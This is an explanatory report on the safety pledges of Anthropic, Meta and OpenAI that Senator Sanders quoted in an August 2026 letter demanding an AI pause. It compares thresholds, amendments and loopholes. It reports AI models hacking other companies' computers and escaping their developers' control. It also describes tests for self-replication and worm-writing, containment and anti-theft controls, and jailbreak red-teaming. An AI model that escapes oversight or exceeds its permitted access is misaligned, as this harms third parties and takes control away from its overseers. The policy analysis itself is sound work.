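# The company safety pledges quoted in Bernie Sanders' August 2026 letter on pausing AI

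## The letter and its argument

On August 10, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wrote to the heads of three American AI companies and told them to pause AI development. The letter went to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Sanders based his argument on the companies' published safety pledges, quoting one from each. He wrote that the time to act on the pledges had come and called the companies' continued work a "betrayal" of those pledges. Axios published the letter first, in *Sanders calls for AI development pause*. Sanders also read it word for word in an Instagram video, as ThePrint reported in *Bernie Sanders calls on Altman, Amodei, Zuckerberg to halt AI development* (2026).

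### What Sanders wrote

The letter is less than two pages long, and the pledges appear about halfway through. Sanders began by writing that AI had that week created new viruses "for the first time ever" and that, in the wrong hands, such work could lead to bioweapons that kill tens of millions of people. TechRepublic noted in *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development* (2026) that the viruses infect bacteria and that researchers designed them in controlled work. Sanders then turned to loss of control, writing that an OpenAI model had hacked into another company's computers and that Anthropic and Meta had since reported that their own models had escaped control in similar ways.

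Sanders next cited the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had said that the incidents "should serve as a wake-up call", and employees of the AI companies, who had asked for an international mechanism to slow development. Sanders described this mechanism as "a pause button". He wrote that the companies were nevertheless "still racing ahead" and spending tens of billions of dollars on systems that no one could fully understand or control.

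Sanders then made the charge of betrayal and listed the three pledges. His argument came in the next two sentences: "That moment is here. AI capabilities HAVE reached a critical threshold." He supported it by quoting the head of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, who had compared AI models to "digital nuclear weapons" and "a doomsday device". He demanded that the three men "stand by your words" and pause, and warned that he and his Senate colleagues would take appropriate action if the men did not.

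Sanders argues that the companies promised to stop at a certain point, have reached it, and must therefore stop. He quoted the promises but offered much less evidence that the companies had reached that point. He cited no company's assessment of any model and no definition of the threshold he had in mind. Ratcliffe's comparison is an opinion about how dangerous AI is in general, and is little help in judging whether a given model meets a given company's test. The letter also omits the news that would have helped Sanders most. The week before, OpenAI had slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because internal evaluations could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, as The Next Web reported in *Bernie Sanders told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026).

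Sanders gave a year for each pledge but didn't name the source documents. The table names them and separates the condition in each pledge from the step the company promised to take.

| Company | Year | Condition | Promised step | Source document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with. . . safety procedures" | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0 (September 2023) |
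| Meta | 2025 | "reached the critical risk threshold and cannot be mitigated" | "we will stop development" | Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) |
| OpenAI | 2025 | capabilities reach a "critical" threshold (otherwise Sanders' paraphrase) | "halt further development" until strong safeguards are in place (the last part is Sanders' paraphrase) | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) |

The three companies' conditions differ. Anthropic's compares the company's ability to scale, meaning make its AI systems more capable, with its ability to keep up with its own safety procedures, and it includes no "critical threshold". Meta's requires both that a model reach the critical level and that mitigation fail. OpenAI's, as Sanders paraphrased it, takes effect at the critical level and lasts until safeguards are ready. Any one of these conditions could be met without the other two, so "that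 moment" is three separate moments, and evidence that one company has reached its own does not show whether the others have.

### Safety frameworks and the promises in them

All three quotations come from safety frameworks, public documents in which a company says what it will do as its models gain dangerous capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for such capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company published a framework that September. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to that month's revision of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

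The if-then commitment is central to these documents. Its general form is that if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, sets out this form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

His worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer checks for this ability with evaluations, which range from simple question-and-answer tests to laboratory exercises with human participants. The "then" requires the developer to ensure that even a determined user reliably fails to get such advice from the model, and that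 terrorists are very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even store the model until it can.

In the frameworks, a threshold is the level of capability or risk that triggers stricter rules. Safeguards, which Meta calls mitigations, are measures against misuse, theft or unauthorized action by a model.

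Under this design, a company has to pause only if a model reaches a threshold before adequate safeguards are ready. This matters for Sanders' argument because most of his letter is about danger, and very little of it is about whether the companies' safeguards were adequate. The exception is the escaped models, which are some evidence that safeguards were inadequate. The difficulty of testing models gives his argument some support. Evaluations usually set a model easier tasks than the real ones, so they are better at showing that a model is far from a threshold than that it has crossed one. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests show a model coming near the threshold. He expects that a developer without safeguards would probably have to pause at the first warning signs.

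Karnofsky gives several reasons for a company to bind itself with a conditional pledge. One is political. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who never expect them can sign the same text, since the doubters think they will have to do little beyond some testing. The pledge also gives developers a schedule. If they expect a model to reach a threshold in a certain number of years, they know when the safeguards have to work, and Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to step up hiring for this reason. Karnofsky also hoped that voluntary commitments would serve as a trial run for regulation and that companies would compete on safeguards. Finally, a conditional pledge means no one has to take heavy precautions on models that do not need them.

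On May 21, 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would state the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

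Under the commitments, the companies also promise, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no available mitigation would keep its risks below the thresholds, according to AGORA's archived copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sanders did not use this promise, although it covers development as well as release and is the only one that all three of his addressees had made in identical words.

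The commitments would have given Sanders less leverage than their wording suggests. The signatories set their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". The text describes the commitments as voluntary and allows a company's approach to "evolve" if the company publicly explains the change. In the UK government's announcement, Bengio, whom Sanders quotes in the letter, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

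METR compared twelve company safety frameworks and found conditions for halting development in eight and conditions for halting deployment in nine. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were in both groups, so Sanders had good reason to treat all three as having published a written stopping condition.

### What "betrayal" requires

To betray a commitment is more than to do something dangerous after having once promised to be careful. For Sanders' charge to hold against a company, four things must be true of it:

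1. It made the promise that Sanders described, with no condition or exception that changes its meaning.
2. The promise was still in force on August 10, 2026.
3. The trigger, the condition that brings the promise into effect, had come about.
4. The company did not do what it had promised.

The following sections test these points in turn, starting with the wording of each pledge. If any of them does not hold for a company, that company has not betrayed its commitment, though it may deserve other criticism. For example, a company that withdraws a pledge before its trigger occurs has not broken it. Critics may fairly reply that a pledge a company can drop as soon as it becomes burdensome was never worth much, but that criticism is about the withdrawal and needs different evidence. Such a withdrawal is possible in Anthropic's case, because the company had published seven further versions of its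 policy by May 2026, according to the dates in METR's *Published company policies*.

A harder problem is who decides whether the trigger has been met. The Next Web observed that the companies' commitments depend on internal risk thresholds, not on a letter from a senator. Meta's promise, as Sanders quoted it, similarly depends on an assessment. It applies to a model that "is assessed to have reached" the critical level, and the quoted words do not name the assessor. On a narrow reading, the promise takes effect only when the company itself finds that a model has reached that level. On a wider reading, it takes effect when a model actually reaches that level, even if the company has chosen not to check or has assessed the model too leniently.

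Sanders' argument depends on the wider reading, because he declared the threshold reached without waiting for any company to agree. The narrow reading, under which a pledge applies only when the company says its threshold has been reached, fits Meta's wording better. But a pledge of that kind gives the public very little, and the Seoul text lends the wider reading some support, because it calls for thresholds that make it possible to assess whether a breach has occurred.

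Outsiders have trouble applying any such test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' documents, found the commitments so vague that it is difficult to determine whether a company has kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice then in use among its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that the frameworks had grown fuller by July 2026 but still had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decision. On some of the four points, then, outsiders can establish only that the public evidence does not show a breach, not that none occurred.

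### The companies' replies

None of the three companies had publicly replied to Sanders when The Next Web published its article on the day of the letter. Reports from ThePrint and TechRepublic over the next two days include no reply either.

On August 31 OpenAI responded to an August 10 letter from Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, who had written separately from Sanders with questions about the incidents involving OpenAI's models. In a follow-up on September 2, Casar (2026) told Altman that the response was "insufficient" and listed what it had left out. By Casar's account, OpenAI did not answer his questions about which level of its Preparedness Framework it had assigned to the models involved, who had made that decision and when, and whether the safeguards for that level were ready before testing started. The assigned level bears directly on Sanders' charge, because it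 would have shown whether OpenAI itself had placed the models at one of its thresholds, and so whether Sanders had a case under the narrow reading of the trigger.

### The September restatement and the bill

On September 3 Sanders and Casar announced a bill, and a press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, restated the pledges in looser terms. According to the release, Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop once their technologies went beyond their ability to operate safely, unless safeguards were in place. Anthropic had made "a similar commitment" that applied if the technology "outpaces its own guardrails".

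The release quotes only the promised steps and paraphrases all the conditions in ways that change their meaning. It omits the word "critical", so nothing shows that Meta and OpenAI had tied their promises to a defined level. It also merges Meta's requirement that mitigation must have failed into a single condition shared with OpenAI. A reader who had only the release would take the three pledges for one general promise to stop when AI becomes unsafe, but none of the three quotations in the August letter promises that.

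The accusation also changed. In August, Sanders wrote of betrayal and asserted that AI had reached a critical threshold. The release repeats neither statement and instead says: "None of these companies have taken meaningful steps to back up these words." This claim is broader and in one respect easier to refute, since a single meaningful step by any of the three companies would disprove it. Its truth therefore depends largely on what counts as meaningful. OpenAI had slowed Astra's release in early August, but it released the model on the same day as Sanders' announcement, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

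The bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently prohibit developing or deploying superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new federal agency had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the release calls "the corporate death penalty".

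Sanders' office presented the bill as a way to hold the companies "to their words", but its pause differs from the ones they pledged. Under the pledges, a company stops when a condition is met and resumes when its own safeguards are good enough. The bill would make every developer of advanced AI stop at once, regardless of what its models could do or how well it had protected them, and a regulator would decide when work could resume. Unlike the August letter's argument, the bill does not depend on whether any company had reached its threshold.

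Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on September 23, endorsed by several employees of AI companies, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had failed to agree on much milder rules.

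## Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause when safety measures fall behind

The sentence Sanders (2026) quoted from Anthropic is on the second page of version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic (2023) put into effect on September 19, 2023. The table shows the original sentence beside the version in his letter.

| Part of the sentence | RSP version 1.0 | The letter |
|---|---|---|
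| Opening | "Anthropic's commitment to follow the ASL scheme thus implies that we" | Replaced with "Anthropic said it would" |
| Promised step | "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Same words |
| Condition | "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with" | Same words |
| What Anthropic must comply with | "the safety procedures" | ". . . safety procedures" |
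| Which procedures | "for the corresponding ASL" | Left out, with no mark |

The ellipsis in the letter replaces only the word "the". Just after it, Sanders made a more important cut by leaving off the last four words of the original sentence, and readers have no sign that these words are missing.

ASL stands for AI Safety Level. Each level pairs a degree of danger with a list of required safety measures, so the full sentence refers to the list for a particular kind of model. Checking whether Anthropic has kept the promise means finding the model's level and seeing whether Anthropic has the measures listed for it. Without the last four words, "safety procedures" could mean anything that might make AI safe, which makes the pledge look broader and vaguer than it was. The cut does not reverse the pledge's meaning, because the condition is still that Anthropic's safety work has fallen behind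 its scaling. The later press release from Senator Sanders's office restored part of what was missing, since its phrase "own guardrails" makes clear that the standard is Anthropic's.

Sanders also dropped the words "thus implies". Anthropic presented the pledge as a consequence of its system of levels. The detailed rules are elsewhere in the document. In the blog post that introduced the policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. Anthropic also wrote that the policy would not disrupt existing products, and compared it to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling a product.

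Anthropic itself treated the sentence Sanders quoted as important. Later in 2023 it repeated the pledge to the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* and called it "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP". The wording there is almost identical, with "scaling capability" in place of the policy's "scaling ability", and it still ties the pledge to the corresponding level.

### How the safety levels worked

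Anthropic modeled its levels loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for work with dangerous biological materials. Anthropic's levels cover only catastrophic risks, which it defined as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model. Its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

ASL-1 was for systems that obviously pose no such risk, like a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model then, at ASL-2 and thought its competitors' models probably belonged there too. A model at this level shows early signs of dangerous abilities but adds little actual danger. For example, it might give information about bioweapons, but the information is either available through a search engine or too unreliable to be useful.

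A model reached ASL-3 if it could substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. To test for the second criterion, Anthropic drafted five sample tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to write a worm that spreads to badly protected computers, and another was to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

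A model could be classified as ASL-3 even if Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic counted whatever the model could do after extra work costing less than 1% of its original training, and it assumed that someone who stole the model could remove the refusals for less than that. The level therefore described a model's knowledge and capabilities. Anthropic counted safeguards as part of its ability to comply, which it compared against that level.

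Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined. Unlike the biosafety levels, which cover pathogens that already exist, the higher AI levels would describe systems that nobody had built, and Anthropic expected any definition it wrote in 2023 to soon be out of date. It called this approach "building the airplane while flying it". It offered only guesses at what might qualify, such as a model that had become the main source of national security risk in a field like cyberattacks, or one that could copy itself and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, and to design tests for its warning signs, before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

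### How a test could stop training

Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to test its models for the next level's abilities every three months and each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without improvements in method, so it rises with better algorithms as well as more chips.

Anthropic wanted the tests to trigger a warning while a model was still about a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. Suppose a model falls just short of triggering the warning at one check, then triggers it at the next, after its effective compute has grown fourfold. Because four is less than six, the model is still below the dangerous level, and Anthropic has some time to act.

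What Anthropic had to do next depended on its containment measures, the ones that guard against the risks of merely possessing a model:

1. If the containment measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic had to activate them and could then continue training.
2. If they were not ready, it had to pause training and study how dangerous the model was.
3. If the study showed that the test had been too cautious and that the model was not close to the next level, Anthropic could write new tests, amend the policy and resume.
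4. If the model was close to the next level, training had to stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
5. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic had to lock down access to its weights at once and decide whether to delete them.

Under these rules, people can check the pledge's comparison of two abilities by looking at a model's test results and a list of required safety measures. To invoke the pledge, Sanders would have needed to name both a model whose test results triggered the requirements and a required measure that Anthropic lacked.

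The early warning was less reliable in practice than the policy intended. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed, on its page of policy updates, several ways it had not met the policy's exact terms. It had finished its latest tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict the buffer with any confidence. Anthropic judged that these failures posed minimal risk. The three-day delay is trivial, but the failure to establish the buffer is more serious, because without a buffer a model could pass the dangerous level before any test gave a warning.

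### Whether delaying a release is enough

The detailed rules mostly prevent Anthropic from satisfying the pledge by training ever more powerful models and withholding them from the public. The quoted sentence alone would allow this, because "and/or" lets the company either pause scaling or delay deployment.

Anthropic divided its safety measures according to two kinds of risk. Containment measures deal with the risks of having a dangerous model at all, mainly that someone steals it, and they determine when the company may train. Deployment measures deal with the risks of using the model, and they determine when the company may release it. For ASL-3, the main requirements were:

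- **Containment:** security good enough that criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights, and that even states could not do so without significant expense. Anthropic also had to restrict knowledge of its training techniques to those who needed it, and to define ASL-4.
- **Deployment:** a thorough attempt by world-class experts to get catastrophic help out of the model, which had to fail. Anthropic expected this to take at least many dozens of hours per subject. It also had to run automatic detection of misuse and promptly fix any newly discovered way around the safeguards.

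The step that Anthropic owes therefore depends on which measures are missing.

| Situation | Training | Release |
|---|---|---|
| The tests for ASL-3 do not go off | Continues | Allowed with ASL-2 measures |
| They go off, and both sets of ASL-3 measures are ready | Continues | Allowed |
| They go off, and only the deployment measures are missing | Continues | Delayed |
| They go off, and the containment measures are missing | Paused | Delayed |

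So delaying a release is enough in the third case but not in the fourth. Anthropic made the third case explicit in a footnote to a later version, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The footnote allows training to continue once the security standard is met, even if the deployment standard is not.

Training and deployment overlap more than the table suggests. In 2023 Anthropic applied the deployment measures to its own internal use of a model as well as to public release. The internal uses it promised to log and monitor included reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by producing outputs and receiving scores for them. A missing deployment measure might therefore have delayed part of the training too, although Anthropic did not say so explicitly.

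Sanders demanded that the companies "pause AI development". Anthropic's pledge comes close to that only when containment measures are missing, and then it covers only the model in question and more powerful ones. In the 2023 blog post, Anthropic said it would use its best models from the previous level during such a pause to develop the missing safety measures.

Sanders' examples of models escaping control concern containment. Anthropic gave a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use" as one of its two examples of a containment risk. But its ASL-3 containment measures deal mainly with theft, because it thought an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to survive on its own or get past even simple security. It expected self-sufficient models only at ASL-4. The 2026 incidents with Claude models are therefore more relevant to whether those models had exceeded ASL-3 than to whether Anthropic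 lacked a measure that ASL-3 required.

### The activation of ASL-3 in May 2025

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 measures in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Version 2.2 of the policy had replaced version 1.0 by then, but it was still based on comparing a model's abilities with the company's safeguards. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below this threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

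One of its tests was a controlled trial, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarizes. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring bioweapons. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute found no comparable trial at the other six companies it reviewed, including OpenAI and Meta.

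Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tasks, and that some outside testers had found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule out that the stricter measures were necessary. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, gave the same reason for the measures in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* and described the specific risk as the model helping a novice terrorist. It was debatable whether the tests justified even this cautious conclusion, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined that question.

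The measures were ready because Anthropic had started on them early. After its previous release, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to protect its next top model more strongly whether or not the tests required it. For deployment, it added classifiers, separate AI models that read what users type and what Opus 4 writes and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls against theft. One requires a second person to approve any access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. The weights are very large, so the lower the limit, the longer a theft would take and the better the chance of catching it.

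Anthropic also determined that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protections, and it released the model alongside the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, according to the system card, the technical document that accompanied both models.

In May 2025, Anthropic released a model that, as far as it knew, might help a novice build a bioweapon. In the ordinary sense of the words, its AI might have reached a critical threshold. The pledge still did not require a pause, because Anthropic had the required measures in place by its own assessment.

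However, Anthropic had just changed what the measures had to achieve. Version 2.2 of its policy, which Anthropic called a minor revision, took effect on May 14, days before the release. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only one group of insiders, the "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. The new version also excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Outsiders do not know how many employees that covers, or whether Anthropic's security would have met the earlier standard. If it would not have, Anthropic closed the gap between the model and the required measures partly by lowering the requirement.

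### Exceptions and amendments

Anthropic wrote in version 1.0 that it "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency. Its example was a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe if not stopped, when AI would help defend against it. Anthropic would loosen the rules only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

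Ordinary competition between companies does not qualify for this narrow exception. In 2023 Anthropic also allowed for moving a model from ASL-3 back down to ASL-2 if society's defenses improved or if dangerous information became more widely available. But it would not count other companies' language models as part of such a change, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". Sanders could have used this passage to answer the argument that one company cannot stop while the others continue.

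Anthropic's pledge gave existing customers more protection from a pause than Sanders' wording suggests. The company promised that its partners would keep access to the models they already had. If it learned after a release that a model was more dangerous than it had thought, it would stop offering the model to new customers and look for serious risks among existing ones, but it expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model completely. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which suggests that it saw a long one as a real possibility.

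The general power to amend the policy matters more than any of these exceptions. Under version 1.0, Anthropic could change the policy with the approval of its board of directors after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it had set up to hold the company accountable and that appoints some of the directors. The Trust's consent was not required, and no one else outside the company had a say. Anthropic had to publish each change before acting on it. It expected most changes to be small, such as adding a level or adjusting a test, but it did not limit their size.

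Anthropic used this power to drop its promise to define ASL-4 in advance. It removed the promise in version 2.1, which took effect in March 2025, on the grounds that it "would add unnecessary complexity", since dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. Two months later it released Opus 4 under ASL-3. The journalist Garrison Lovely drew attention to the change in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and denied that Anthropic could update its commitments at any time, citing the role of the board and the Trust. The company later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the policy still lacked the warning-sign tests Anthropic had promised in 2023.

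Lovely's point matters for the pledge Sanders quoted because version 1.0 lists defining ASL-4 and its tests among the ASL-3 containment measures, and it requires a pause in training if any of those measures are missing. If the 2023 text had still applied and Opus 4 had counted as an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would have had to stop training it until those tests existed. Anthropic could object on both points, since it had amended the text through its own published procedure and had never confirmed that the model was at ASL-3. The second objection is weaker, because the 2023 rules required a pause when a model came close to the next level, even without proof that it had reached it.

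## Meta's 2025 pledge to stop when a critical risk cannot be mitigated

Sanders quoted Meta's words exactly but ended the sentence early, with a period after "we will stop development". In the Frontier AI Framework, which Meta (2025) published on February 3, 2025, the sentence continues "and implement the measures outlined in Table 1". Meta used the sentence twice in the framework, both times with this ending.

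Table 1 lists Meta's response to each level of risk. For the highest level, Critical, the response is a pause that starts with an investigation and can end even if Meta has not made the model safer.

Meta gave its pledge less prominence than Anthropic had given its own. Meta's blog post introducing the framework, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), does not mention stopping development. Meta opened the post with the benefits of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run, and described the framework as an outline of how it considers risk when deciding whether to release a model.

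### What Table 1 adds

Meta labeled the Critical level "Stop development", but in the measures for that level it wrote of a pause. If a model appears to make one of the attacks on Meta's list possible, Meta pauses development and investigates whether anything else would still prevent a catastrophe. Meta then follows four steps:

1. It puts mitigations in place to bring the risk down to moderate levels, as far as it can.
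2. It looks for other barriers to the catastrophe through threat modeling, an exercise in which experts work out how particular attackers might use the model.
3. If it finds such barriers, it adds them to the framework as new threat scenarios, tests the model again and assigns it to whichever threshold now fits.
4. If it finds none, it keeps looking for mitigations and does not develop the model further until it has identified adequate ones.

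The third step can move a model from Critical to High, where Meta may not release it but may continue training it. Meta reasons that each threat scenario describes only one essential part of the path to a catastrophe. Suppose a model lets amateurs do the laboratory work for a biological weapon, but they still have no way to spread the agent. Meta would add a scenario about spreading it, find that the model does not make that possible, and move the model to High.

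This is reasonable if the barrier is real, because an attack that fails at a later stage causes no catastrophe. But the model is as capable as before, and Meta has changed the standard after seeing the test results. Meta also set no minimum for how long a barrier should be expected to last.

The table narrows the promise in other ways too. In the fourth step, Meta stops developing "the model", whereas Sanders asked the companies to pause all AI development. Even for that model, Meta's steps require some development to continue. Meta defined development as training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model before release. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, comes first on its list of example mitigations, and the third step requires new evaluations. The fourth step also lets Meta resume once it has "identified" adequate mitigations, without requiring it to have put them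 in place.

The table is stricter in one respect than the sentence Sanders quoted. That sentence requires a stop only when mitigation is impossible, but the table's pause begins as soon as a model "appears" to make an attack possible, while Meta is still working on mitigations. Sanders could have cited the table to argue that Meta was obliged to pause temporarily at an earlier point than his quotation suggests.

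### The three thresholds

Meta assigned every model that the framework covers to one of three thresholds.

| Threshold | What the model does | What Meta does | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | "Uniquely enables" at least one listed threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context | Stops development and follows the four steps | A small number of experts |
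| High | Helps significantly toward a threat scenario but does not enable any | Does not release the model; reduces the risk to moderate levels | A core research team |
| Moderate | Gives no significant help toward a threat scenario | Releases the model, with mitigations that depend on the test results and the type of release | Depends on the type of release |

A model at High may therefore be so dangerous that Meta must not release it to the public, but the pledge Sanders quoted does not apply to it.

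Meta calls the help that a model gives an attacker "uplift". Researchers can measure uplift with a controlled trial like Anthropic's. Meta counted other AI models among the resources available to the control group. As competitors' models improve, the control group gets better at the task, so the same Meta model provides less uplift and its risk rating could drop from High to Moderate.

Meta allowed itself to weigh a model's benefits against its risks only below the Critical threshold, so in principle it could not continue with a model at Critical merely because the model would be very useful. But Meta did let cost limit its security at that level. It promised protection against hacking and theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", a condition it did not attach to its security for models at High.

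### The attacks on Meta's list

A model can reach the Critical risk level only through a threat scenario on Meta's list. Meta named six catastrophic outcomes and described eight scenarios that could lead to them.

| Catastrophic outcome | Threat scenarios |
|---|---|
| Automated break-ins at well-protected companies | A model carries out an entire attack on a fully updated network, for example to demand a ransom or steal trade secrets |
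| Automated attacks through unknown software flaws | A model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take expert teams a month or more to find |
| Widespread economic damage from scams | A model runs long scams from start to finish, from winning a victim's trust to moving the money |
| Spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to less skilled people | Small groups gain the knowledge for complex chemical and biological work, or can consistently carry out the laboratory procedures |
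| Spread of high-impact biological weapons to skilled people | A well-resourced group produces a high-impact agent in quantity, or improves a medium-impact agent to match one |
| High-impact biological weapons with new capabilities | A group with extensive resources develops a new agent meaningfully faster |

An outcome had to meet four criteria to be on the list. It had to be catastrophic, and its effects had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. It had to be "net new", meaning existing tools could not already cause it at the same scale, at the same cost or for the same kind of attacker. It also had to be plausible, which for Meta meant that someone could trace a path to it and simulate part of that path in a test.

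Collman, Rogero and Brewer objected to the plausibility criterion in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an April 2025 essay in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They pointed out that failing to find a path to a harm does not show that no path exists, yet Meta left out every harm that it could not trace in advance. Meta partly addressed this problem by promising periodic workshops with experts to look for new outcomes and scenarios, but these workshops would still miss any danger that the experts did not think of.

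All of Meta's scenarios in 2025 concerned people misusing a model. The list did not include losing control of a model, which was Sanders' main worry. His letter opened with companies "losing control" of their technology and ended by telling them to "Stop building machines that humans cannot control." Meta mentioned deception by a model only as something that could make test results unreliable, and automated AI research only as something that could strengthen a model's other abilities. Meta wrote that its approach let it concentrate on the most urgent outcomes instead of "a wide range of theoretical risks".

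Under the 2025 framework that Sanders quoted, a model could not reach Critical just by escaping its developers' control. The framework allowed for outcomes in entirely new areas, and Meta added loss of control in the 2026 successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked a third party during tests, and Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg about it three days before Sanders wrote to him. Under the 2025 text, the hack would matter mainly as evidence of what the model could do for a human attacker.

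### What "uniquely enable" means

In the appendix, Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome. A model meets the Critical threshold if "a specified threat scenario would not occur without this particular model".

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, called the word "uniquely" unclear the week the framework came out. It asked whether a model would still count if another model could enable the same attack, or if a small group of human experts could design the same weapon.

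The appendix partly answers the first question. If attackers can get the same help from another company's model, the attack could occur without "this particular model", and Meta's model would not be unique. Two companies with equally dangerous models could then each cite the other's model, and neither would have to stop. The answer about human experts depends on the scenario. Some of Meta's scenarios involve small groups with little skill, who might be unable to do the work themselves even if experts elsewhere could.

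Meta's two definitions of "frontier AI" create a related gap. In the introduction, the term covers models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones, but in the appendix it covers only those that exceed them. Under the appendix's definition, the framework would not cover a Meta model that only matched its competitors.

A good argument for comparing a model with what already exists is that stopping its development protects no one if it adds nothing to what attackers can do. *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes thresholds like Meta's as a way to accommodate dual use, since the same skill can serve attackers and defenders. It also warns that thresholds based only on capabilities can miss how people would use a system after its release. Meta similarly wanted to avoid "over-ascribing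 risk" to a model because of a single capability. The argument for comparison is strongest when the dangerous help is already widely available, and much weaker when several companies will soon make the same help available at around the same time.

### When a risk "cannot be mitigated"

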